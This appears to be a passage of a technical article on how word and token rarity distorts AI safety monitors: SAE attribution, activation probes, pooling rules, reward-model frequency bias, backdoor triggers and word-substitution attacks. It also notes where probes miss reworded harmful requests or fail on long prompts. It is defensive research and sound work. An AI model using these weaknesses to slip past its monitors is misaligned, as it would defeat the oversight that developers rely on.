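In the first case study, OpenAI had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and the model had begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many were associated with output words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

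They then tested the features by steering, that is, strengthening or suppressing a feature's direction while the model writes. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more features that could change the amount of misbehaviour, and its features had a larger effect on average.

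The second case study concerned a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of answers, the attribution list again had more features with an effect, and the average effect was again larger.

Strengthening one feature increased misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, more than any other feature on either study's list. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and an investigator who saw only those texts might have labelled it "politics". But steering with it made the model's writing provocative and aggressive, often with violent language, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

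These results are good evidence that attribution finds influential features better than a difference in activation does. They do not establish how much rarity affects the ranking, because the study did not compare the top features with others of the same density. The steering tests are essential because a high attribution score alone could be due to chance. The top 100 of two million features are the highest 1 in 20,000, so even if all the scores were normally distributed noise, these features would lie about 3.9 standard deviations or more above the mean.

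### Attribution to input words

Some dashboards highlight the input words that contributed most to an output. The top-ranked words can include some of the most common tokens in the language.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six attribution methods on BERT and its successor ModernBERT. They first trained the models on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One set contained only full stops and commas, and another contained only "table", "the" and full stops. No token carried information about the label, so an unbiased method should have ranked each kind of token first equally often over many sequences.

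The attribution methods had consistent preferences. On the set of full stops and commas, ranking by the gradient alone strongly favoured the start of the sequence in ModernBERT, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. In a third set, each sequence contained the same punctuation marks once each, in random order. Kamp and colleagues measured the preference for particular marks on a scale where 0 means no preference, and the average over the six methods was 0.19 in BERT and 0.29 in ModernBERT. Each mark appeared equally often, so its frequency in this task cannot explain the preference. Two common checks on explanation quality gave values near zero for all six methods and did not reveal the bias.

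Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise texts that describe causes and effects, which both did almost perfectly. For BERT, a method called LIME mostly selected relevant words such as "produce" and "increases". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients also ranked punctuation and words like "the" first in some texts. Function words and punctuation ranked first more often in texts with no causal statement, where there was no clear signal. This is a concern for safety monitoring because most conversations are harmless, and a dashboard that explains a harmless message's score may highlight full stops when the message has no clear signal.

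A more direct test of frequency was inconclusive. In *Towards Explainability in NLP*, Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to a prediction, to BERT and two related models. They used 1,000 test texts from each of three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared how often the 30% of words with the highest attribution occurred in the task's training data with how often all words of the same part of speech did.

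The highly ranked words often had a lower mean frequency, but their median frequency was not clearly different, and the results varied between models and tasks. Dong and colleagues concluded that the relationship was "not certain". A few very common words can produce this pattern. If nine words occur 10 times each and a tenth occurs 10,000 times, the mean is 1,009 and the median is 10. Leaving out the common word lowers the mean to 10 but does not change the median. Very common words may therefore be important less often, without rare words in general being more important.

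Both studies used small classifiers, and neither examined a safety monitor. They don't support the idea that attribution to words automatically favours rare words.

### How people read the results

Even an accurate ranking can mislead its reader. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with words coloured at different intensities and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. A perfect reader would rely only on the colour.

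In the first of three studies, 50 people rated words in 150 English review sentences with randomly assigned colours. In the second, 25 people did the same with German sentences and a fact-checking task. The third used English reviews again, with 60 people and colours based on integrated gradients for a real model.

Word frequency had a statistically significant effect on the ratings in the third study (p < 0.0001), but not in the first English study (p = 0.108) or the German study. The third study's colours came from a real model, so they may have been related to other properties of the words, although the analysis allowed for colour intensity, word length and several other factors. These results are limited evidence that frequency can affect readers. They do not establish that readers overrate rare words, because Schuff and colleagues do not report whether rare words seemed more or less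 important.

Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. In the first, the ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, they levelled off at around 15 letters. Rare words tend to be longer than common ones, so rarity could affect the ratings indirectly through length. "Apixaban" has eight letters, close to the length English readers rated highest.

A longer word also has a larger coloured area. When Schuff and colleagues displayed importance as bars separate from the text, the effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of frequency remained significant. Some participants also said they based their ratings on what they themselves thought should matter. An investigator looking for drug misuse might similarly give too much weight to a highlighted drug name.

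*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the colour of an adjacent word also affects how important people think a word is, and that left and right neighbours have different effects. An investigator may therefore judge a highlighted drug name differently when it appears in a column of highlighted names than when it is highlighted alone, even if its score is the same.

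Dashboards can show how rarely a listed feature fires, as Neuronpedia does, but a low density is easy to overinterpret. If an SAE has 10,000 features that each fire on one token in 10,000, a 400-token prompt will contain about 400 of their firings on average, so finding some of them on the list is unsurprising. Neuronpedia also lets users run their own text through a model, so an investigator could check whether a harmless list of the same drugs activates the feature just as strongly.

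## Trained probes, and how pooling over tokens magnifies rare spikes

Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can in principle ignore rarity.

A linear probe scores an activation *x* as *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* is a vector of weights and *b* is a constant. If a rare word shifts the activation by *r*, the score changes by *w* · *r*, which can be positive, negative or zero. A distance score, by contrast, rises with a large enough shift in any direction. If rare words are equally common in the harmful and harmless training examples, giving weight to rarity generally doesn't help the probe separate the two sets. The pharmacist's drug names could then move the activation far from average without changing the probe's score.

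### Rarity as a shortcut

But the two sets of examples may well differ in vocabulary. Suppose developers take the harmful examples from requests about nerve agents and the harmless ones from everyday chat. The harmful examples contain rarer words, so a probe can do well in training by responding to rarity. If the harmful examples are instead short, blunt questions and the harmless ones come from technical work, the probe may score rare words as harmless and miss dangerous requests in specialist language.

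*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that high accuracy doesn't rule out such a shortcut. To apply its argument to rarity, let *T* be 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and let *N* be 1 for texts with rare words and 0 for the rest. A probe that computes *T* + 0.5*N* gives harmful texts 1 or 1.5 and harmless texts 0 or 0.5. It ranks every harmful text above every harmless one, for a perfect AUROC of 1, yet rare words raise a harmless text's score from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the lowest score of a harmful text.

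Klein measured this kind of dependence on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one test, Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then changed only the opinion of the food. For the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, this change moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service.

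A property can become a shortcut even if it has no natural connection with the label. First-person words such as "I" and "my" appear in about two-thirds of both positive and negative product reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that these words were correlated with one label, adding or removing them typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap. The systematic effect mostly disappeared when the training data had no such correlation. Klein did not test word frequency, but a difference in rarity between harmful and harmless examples would be the same kind of correlation.

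Rare words can also become shortcuts by chance. If half of all training prompts are harmful, a word unrelated to harm that occurs in three prompts has a 25% chance of appearing only in harmful prompts or only in harmless ones. For a word in 20 prompts, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. Out of 10,000 unrelated words that each occur in three prompts, about 2,500 would therefore match the label perfectly by accident. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach high performance by memorising word identities.

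Some of these associations are more than chance. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Less frequent tokens were more strongly associated with one side or the other, and the pattern held on 1,961 pairs that had not been used to choose the tokens. The labels record which answer was better, so the result only suggests that rare words might also be strong cues to harm.

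### What safety probes have picked up

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that safety probes rely on surface cues. Their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but caught at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a separate collection. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually reached over 95% accuracy on the familiar datasets, so vocabulary and phrasing were enough to predict the label there.

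GPT-4o then made the harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them. After GPT-4o also reworded the prompts, the probes flagged at most about 17%, so phrasing evidently mattered a great deal. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". But "kill" is a common word, and these results are evidence of shortcuts in general, not of an effect of rarity in particular.

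Developers can look for such cues before training. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe for conversations that could lead to serious harm in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their first synthetic examples relied too heavily on particular words, so they changed how they generated the data and used a word-counting classifier to remove examples dominated by words like "minor" and "trivial". Some word cues remained, and a LessWrong summary, *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, reports that the probe rated a message about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes.

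### Rare tokens where training data are thin

Even without any shortcut, a probe's scores are less reliable for activations unlike those it was trained on. For a linear probe fitted by ordinary least squares to *n* examples, the standard error of the score at a new activation is about

*σ* √[(1 + *d*²)/*n*]

where *σ* is the typical size of the probe's errors in training and *d* is the Mahalanobis distance of the new activation from the training examples. With 70,000 examples and a distance of 64, which is typical for activations of 4,096 numbers, the standard error is 0.24*σ*. At ten times the distance it is 2.4*σ*. Most probes use a different loss and a penalty on large weights, which changes these figures, but the general problem remains.

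A rare word that would set off a distance-based monitor can therefore also make a probe's score less certain. The resulting error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it causes both misses and false alarms.

A model's representations of rare terms may also lack the linear structure that a linear probe relies on. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) finds that models form linear representations of factual relations only once the terms involved have occurred often enough in training. It is unknown whether this applies to a property like harmful intent.

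The nearest evidence from a production system comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a probe built at Anthropic to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared it with separate language models trained for the same task, setting every detector to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chats. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than those models did. This could be because the requests contained unfamiliar terms or because their subject matter was close to weapons research.

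### Frequency bias in reward models

Nobody appears to have measured how a safety probe's score changes with word frequency. The closest measurement concerns reward models, which developers train to score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. The paper repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

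More frequent English words tended to get higher scores. Positive words are also more frequent, which could explain the pattern for the first two questions, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for each word's sentiment. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which higher frequency went with a significantly higher score.

| Question | Without the sentiment control | With the sentiment control |
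|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to explain much of the effect on the "best" question but not on the "worst" one. Controlling for sentiment requires a sentiment rating for each word, so the analysis with that control probably also covered fewer words, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models favor common words because of "leakage from the pretrained base models". A reward model starts out as a language model trained to predict text, which usually gives common words higher probability, and some of that preference may survive. They also found that reward models built on the same base model ranked words slightly more alike than their benchmark positions would predict, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that familiar words are often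 better answers to such questions. The effect is only a tendency, since one model ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012, above "wonder" and "hope".

The study shows that a score learned from human judgments can depend on word frequency without anyone intending it. Rarer words got lower rewards, so a monitor that treated a low reward as a warning would tend to flag rarer words. Reward models differ from safety probes in two ways, however. Developers usually train a reward model's whole network, whereas training a probe leaves the underlying model unchanged. A reward model's labels also record preference, not harm.

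### Turning token scores into one score

A probe that scores every token needs a way to combine the scores, which researchers call pooling. Mean pooling gives every token equal weight, while max pooling keeps only the highest score. Rolling-mean pooling averages the scores over each short run of neighbouring tokens, say ten, and keeps the highest average. Some probes need no pooling because they read only the last token, as in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026).

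Monitors that can interrupt an answer effectively use the maximum token score. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible misuse while Claude is writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) points out that the decision to stop an answer can't be retracted, so one high score is enough to stop it.

This makes a small difference between common and rare tokens much larger. Suppose a common token in a harmless text exceeds the threshold 0.01% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. If the tokens are independent, a text of 1,000 common tokens triggers an alarm with probability

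1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Replacing 50 of them with rare tokens raises this to

1 − 0.9999⁹⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 45%

Real tokens are not independent. If the 50 rare tokens were all copies of one drug name that triggered the probe either every time or never, the probability would stay at about 10%. With forty different drug names, it would probably be between 10% and the figure for independent tokens.

Length has a similar effect. Under the same assumptions, a text of 10,000 common tokens would trigger an alarm 63% of the time.

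The next table compares the pooling rules on texts of 1,000 tokens. Harmless rare tokens score 8, tokens in a harmful passage score 6 and all others score 0.

| Text | Maximum | Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, one rare token | 8 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Harmless, 50 rare tokens far apart | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Harmless, 50 rare tokens in a row | 8 | 8 | 0.4 |
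| Harmful passage of 20 tokens | 6 | 6 | 0.12 |

The maximum ranks all three harmless texts above the harmful one. The mean suppresses a single spike, but it also dilutes the harmful passage and ranks it below both texts with 50 rare tokens. The rolling mean handles scattered rare words but fails when they come in a row. In the pharmacist's list, pieces of drug names alternate with doses and instructions. If half the tokens in a stretch scored 8, the rolling mean would be 4, which is still below the harmful passage's score but much closer to it than the score from a single rare word.

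The best pooling rule also depends on how widely the evidence of harm is spread. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the mean and two weighted averages, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The maximum came close on a set of medical records, where particular words may have been decisive. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the maximum worked best for detecting social and governance topics, and the last token for environmental ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the maximum worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC, but it fitted its probes only to last tokens.

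### Pooling in production

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that averaging over all tokens works poorly on long inputs, because the other tokens dilute a short dangerous passage. They instead used a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token and half to the previous average, and took its highest value as the final score. A single token scoring 8 after a run of zeros would still raise the average to 4, so this rule protects against rare tokens much less than a ten-token mean does.

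Kramár and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging, among other pooling rules, on prompts for Gemini with a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. Most of each prompt was computer code, and the attack prompts also contained a harmful request. They trained the probes below and chose their thresholds on much shorter prompts. "MultiMax" adds up the highest token score from each of several scoring rules (here, 20) learned together.

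| Pooling rule | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest weighted mean of 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The same MultiMax probe flagged only 1.1% of ordinary short prompts. Length alone could explain most of the increase. If 1.1% of 10,000-token texts caused a false alarm, and each 10,000-token stretch were independent, about 64% of 900,000-token texts would cause one. Kramár and colleagues did not separate the false alarms by token frequency, so their results show how dangerous isolated high scores are in long texts, but not how many of those scores come from rare tokens.

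In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's output over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise one token with a misleadingly high activation could get a whole conversation flagged. When the probe is in use, they replace the 16-token window with a running average, which needs less memory.

The probe then passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial, it passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually only adds some computation. But the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45, so a high probe score still counts towards refusal.

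A threshold chosen for single passages can be far too low for a whole session. The test data in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* contain about 19 scored passages per session. If 1% of harmless passages caused independent false alarms, about 17% of harmless sessions of that length would have at least one. The paper therefore sets the threshold so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions are flagged. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise argues that a good AUROC doesn't show that a probe's alarms are fit for use, because that also depends on what counts as one case and how well the threshold carries over to new data.

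Even when a monitor's overall false-positive rate is correct, it can flag a few users far more often than others. If 1% of harmless sessions are full of specialist vocabulary, a monitor could flag half of those and 0.5% of the rest, which is about 1% of harmless sessions overall.

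## When rarity is real evidence

Rare words are often the most informative part of a text. The word "apixaban" strongly suggests that a document is about medicine, while "the" could come from almost any document. A developer who removes every effect of rarity from a monitor's scores to stop it from flagging pharmacists may also remove this useful evidence.

### Why search engines give rare words more weight

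Suppose someone is looking for one document in a library of a million. Learning that it contains a word found in half of all documents rules out only half the library. Learning that it contains a word found in ten documents leaves ten candidates. Search engines exploit this through inverse document frequency (IDF), which Karen Spärck Jones proposed in 1972. A common version gives item *i* the weight

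idf(*i*) = log[*N* / (1 + df(*i*))]

where *N* is the number of documents and df(*i*) is the number that contain the item. In this library the weight is about 0.7 for the word in half the documents and 11.4 for the word in ten.

IDF rises with rarity much more slowly than an anomaly score does. If a feature's density falls from 1% to 0.01%, its standardised score when it fires rises tenfold, but its IDF only doubles, from about 4.6 to 9.2.

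### Rarity weighting on SAE features

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, applied IDF to SAE features to match items in one formal system with their counterparts in another. In one task, they took a mathematics problem written in the proof language Lean 4 and searched for the same problem among hundreds of statements in Metamath, which uses very different notation. Other tasks involved computer programs, table columns and medical terms.

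The method ran each item through Gemma-2-9B and used an SAE with 131,072 features to convert the activations into feature strengths, which it averaged over the item's tokens. It then multiplied each average by the feature's IDF, which is higher when fewer items in the collection activate the feature. Finally, it chose the candidate whose weighted features were most similar to those of the original item.

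The table shows some of the results as mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct counterpart. A score of 1 means the correct counterpart always ranked first. The random dictionary has as many entries as the SAE and about as many active per token, but its entries point in random directions.

| Task | Raw activations | SAE, no weighting | Random dictionary with IDF | SAE with IDF |
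|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| YAGO to Wikidata categories | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.797 | 0.962 |

With IDF weighting, the SAE features beat raw activations on all 12 tasks, and on all but one with Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, they did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and led by at most 0.012 in the other three.

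Very common features explain the difference. One feature, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens in a large general collection of text. Without weighting, it was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches. With IDF, it was not among the top five for any of them. In one case, the Chinese term for "fee" had to be matched with "fee for conference". The notation feature supplied 53% of their unweighted similarity, and the correct answer ranked 40th. With IDF, a feature for fees and payments supplied 88% of the similarity, and the correct answer ranked first.

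The random dictionary did worse than raw activations on every task, even with IDF. Some of its entries are rare too, but their rarity isn't related to any concept. So rarity weighting helped only when the features were meaningful.

Whitening the raw activations, which is essentially the rescaling that Mahalanobis distance performs, was no substitute. When Yang and colleagues tried it, the Metamath score rose from 0.210 to 0.465, but the Chinese score fell from 0.650 to 0.136.

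The benefit also depended on which text the frequencies came from. Taking them from general text instead of the Metamath statements lowered the score from 0.661 to 0.190, while taking them from 3,000 other Metamath theorems gave 0.588. Similarly, knowing that drug names are rare in everyday chat is little help in telling one list of prescriptions from another.

### Common features can hide specific ones

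Rarity also matters when a person reads a list of features. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained SAEs on a search model's representations of about 8.8 million passages. One passage gives American prices and incomes in the 1960s. Of the features they show for it, a vague one for "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had a strength of 4.9, and one for financial and social benchmarks of 1960 had a strength of 0.9. With IDF, the vague feature fell to 0 and the specific one rose to 5.8.

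This is a single example, but Park and colleagues also found that the IDF weighting helped when they used the features for search. Removing it lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.343 to 0.274. The unweighted version apparently also dropped adjustments for document length and very strong activations, so the missing IDF weighting may not explain the whole drop. Still, a dashboard that ranked features by raw strength could easily show mostly generic ones at the top.

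### Unusual tokens in triggers and attacks

Security is another reason to keep rarity as evidence. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), early backdoors in language models used rare tokens or phrases. Rare triggers suit an attacker because ordinary users and developers testing the model are unlikely to type them by accident.

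*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered activation as English through the middle and later layers. A monitor checking those layers for French would have missed the switch, but one that flagged unusual input might have caught the Latin.

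*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses SAEs to study similar triggers because sparse features may carry rare triggers that ordinary probes miss. It consistently finds that detecting a trigger is separate from controlling the behaviour, so a rare feature can help flag a trigger without causing the behaviour that follows.

The model's internal activity after a rare trigger may not look rare. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing a trigger with the ten most involved in the model's normal choice of language. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. The trigger evidently reuses components that are also active in everyday text.

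Glitch tokens, whose vectors barely changed during training, can disrupt a model even if nobody has planted a backdoor. In Tang and colleagues' tests, models gave far fewer unsafe answers to harmful requests when smaller tokens replaced the glitch tokens. Developers can list the most under-trained tokens in advance and flag them with few false alarms.

### Detecting word substitutions

The most direct tests of rarity as a warning sign use word-substitution attacks, which replace words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports that in two well-known attacks on film reviews, the new words were typically 12 to 16 times rarer than the ones they replaced. In one of its examples, changing "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" made a classifier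 rate a favourable review as negative. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern across six attacks, with the average word frequency falling in 91% of the altered texts and rising in 8%.

Mozes and colleagues built a detector, FGWS, that replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning. It flags the text only if the classifier then becomes much less confident in its original answer, so a rare word that doesn't affect the answer doesn't trigger a flag. On longer reviews, FGWS caught 76.4% of the reviews altered by one attack and 81.5% of those altered by the other, while flagging 9.3% of unaltered reviews.

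Their results also show that rarity in these texts is evidence of substitution, whether or not the substitution does any damage. As a baseline, they replaced randomly chosen words with random synonyms, which were typically about 67 times rarer than the originals, a larger drop in frequency than in either attack. Yet these replacements lowered the classifier's accuracy only from about 93% to 87%, while one of the two attacks lowered it to 41%. Common words tend to have less common synonyms, so a student with a thesaurus could produce the same pattern.

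Rarity does play some part in the damage, though. When Lu and colleagues replaced words at random, classifiers were less accurate with rarer replacements than with more common ones.

Frequency is a weaker clue when an attack chooses words that fit the sentence. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested FGWS on three datasets in *RTD-Guard*. Its AUROC was about 0.91 against an older attack but only 0.70 to 0.72 against BAE, which uses a language model to propose replacements that suit the context. FGWS is also suited only to attacks that change whole words (*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, 2025).

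Newer detectors rely less on word frequency or don't use it at all. Zhu and colleagues propose one that uses a model trained to spot words that don't belong in their context. It hides the five most suspicious words and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes, which gave an AUROC of about 0.98 against BAE. In unaltered sentences, it typically picks out proper nouns, rare entities and connecting words, but hiding these usually makes little difference to the classifier, so rare words seldom cause a false alarm.

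Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measured how far a text's internal representation moved when they hid one word at a time. The representation moved about 1.9 times as far in attacked texts as in normal ones. The ratio was almost the same when they chose the hidden words at random, which suggests that the whole text had become less stable.

### Identifying a topic is not identifying danger

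The search results support using rarity more narrowly than many monitors do. A search engine uses IDF to weight a match between two texts. If a query doesn't mention apixaban, containing the word doesn't raise a document's score, however rare the word is. A monitor that uses Mahalanobis distance or counts new features has no query to match against, so any rare item can raise its score.

A monitor could work more like a search engine by comparing each conversation with known examples of misuse and giving extra weight to the rare features they share. It would mainly find harms that resemble the examples. Many matches would also share only a topic with them, since a pharmacist and a poisoner can ask about the same drug in the same terms.

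Misbehaviour can also occur without any rare words. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* describes later backdoors that respond to context, such as the year given in a model's instructions, and notes that input filters fail when a trigger depends on meaning. Johnston and colleagues note that anomalous behaviour need not involve a rare codeword or pattern, although backdoor detection typically assumes one. In their models, the cue was an ordinary first name.

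### The condition for rarity to count as evidence

Let *R* be the presence of a rare item in a conversation. Bayes' rule gives

odds of misuse given *R* = odds of misuse beforehand × P(*R* | misuse) / P(*R* | harmless)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Rarity should raise suspicion only when this ratio is above 1, meaning the rare item is more common among bad cases than among harmless ones. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of misuse unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

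The next table uses invented figures and assumes that one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse.

| What the monitor sees | Share of misuse | Share of harmless conversations | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known trigger phrase | 50% | 0.0001% | 500,000 | 98% |
| Names of controlled drugs | 5% | 1% | 5 | 0.05% |
| Specialist vocabulary, equally common in both groups | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.01% |
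| Specialist vocabulary, when misuse mostly uses plain words | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.005% |

All these items are rare in everyday text, but only the trigger phrase would justify treating a conversation as probable misuse. The drug names are also real evidence of misuse, but about 1,999 of every 2,000 conversations containing them would be harmless.

The evidence becomes much weaker if nobody knows which rare item is the trigger. Suppose there are 10,000 rare phrases, each of which independently occurs in one harmless conversation in 100,000, and one of them is a trigger present in every attack. Seeing the trigger phrase has a likelihood ratio of 100,000. But about 9.5% of harmless conversations contain at least one of the 10,000 phrases, so seeing at least one of them has a ratio of only about 10.5.

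FGWS achieved a similar ratio, about 8, with help from its second step, the check on the classifier's answer. It flagged 76.4% of reviews altered by one attack and 9.3% of unaltered reviews. If one review in 1,000 were altered by this kind of attack, fewer than 1% of FGWS's flags would be correct.

The harmless text in the ratio must also cover the same subject as the harmful text. Yang and colleagues tried weighting each feature by how much more often it fired on the items to be matched than on general text. This did nearly as well as IDF on several tasks, but on Metamath it scored 0.102, barely better than no weighting. This is probably because it favoured features shared by all mathematics, which separate theorems from ordinary web pages but not from one another. A probe trained on nerve-agent requests and everyday chat has the same problem, and needs harmless chemistry as its comparison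 instead.

Developers who have only normal text cannot measure the likelihood ratio, so if they treat rarity as a warning, they are assuming the ratio is above 1.

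## Correcting the scores for rarity

Developers can adjust a monitor's scores so that rarity alone raises them less. Nobody appears to have tested these adjustments for that purpose on a safety monitor, so the evidence comes from related tasks and from arithmetic. An adjustment also changes the scale of the scores, so developers need to choose a new threshold, for example one that flags 1% of harmless conversations kept out of the reference set.

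### Comparing tokens of similar frequency

The most direct correction compares each token with others that are about as common. Developers count how often each token occurs in a large body of text, sort the vocabulary into frequency bands, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the activations in each band.

After the correction, the unusual common tokens at 3 and −3 in the earlier two-group example both score 3, and the typical rare token at 4 scores 0. A threshold of 2.11 would flag about 3.5% of all tokens, the same share as before, but only 5% of the flagged tokens would be rare, down from 97%.

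This is harder with real activations. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a band needs at least 4,097 tokens before its matrix has an inverse. Detectors for classification models face the same problem. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method, in which each class has its own mean but all classes share one covariance matrix. Frequency bands could replace classes in this method, but if rare tokens are more scattered than common ones, they will still get higher scores under a shared matrix.

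A less demanding option is to compute the distance score as usual and adjust it afterwards. Developers use harmless text to fit a straight line that predicts the score from the logarithm of token frequency. The monitor then uses the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. The link between frequency and distance weakened from layer to layer in *How is BERT surprised?*, so each layer would need its own line.

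But adjusting the finished score loses some information. Suppose a rare token in the two-group example has a value of 1, which is very unusual for rare tokens. With separate bands for the activations, it scores 3. Its original distance score is only 0.6, because 1 is close to the pooled mean. Distance scores for rare tokens average about 2.9, so the residual is strongly negative, and a monitor that flags only high scores would miss this token.

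A band can also mix tokens that have little in common besides their frequency, such as drug names, Swahili words and fragments of Java variable names. If half the tokens in a band lie around 4 and half around −4, the band's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 4.1. A token at 0 is far from both halves, yet it gets the lowest possible score.

The extreme solution is to give every token its own band. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) does something similar for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It adds a table with one vector per token, which supplies a baseline when the SAE reconstructs an activation, so the features do not have to represent the token itself. Each baseline starts as the activation the model produces when it reads that token without context, and training then adjusts it.

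A monitor could subtract each token's baseline activation before computing a distance, so that it responds mainly to what the context adds. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers, the table of baselines would hold about 525 million numbers. Subtracting a glitch token's baseline would also remove much of what makes that token look odd.

These corrections don't help much if the rare item is a sequence of common tokens, as "levothyroxine" probably is. A correction based on token frequency would treat the pharmacist's list as fairly ordinary text and leave its score high. Using word frequency instead would solve that problem. A monitor that reads only the last token of a reply needs a different adjustment, because that token may be the same in every conversation. Developers could predict its score from the average log frequency of all the words in the conversation.

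Any version of this correction discards rarity even when it is real evidence. A trigger word that otherwise resembles other rare words would score close to 0. Developers could keep a separate list of triggers and under-trained tokens, but it would cover only the ones they know about.

### Subtracting a background model

Relative Mahalanobis distance does not require any token counts. It compares an activation with two bodies of text, the reference set and a broader background:

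RMD(*y*) = MD(*y*) − MD₀(*y*)

MD is the activation's squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference set, and MD₀ is its squared distance from the background. If an unusual word raises both by the same amount, its effect cancels in the difference MD − MD₀. Up to a constant and a factor of two, this difference is the logarithm of how much more probable the activation is under the background's Gaussian than under the reference set's.

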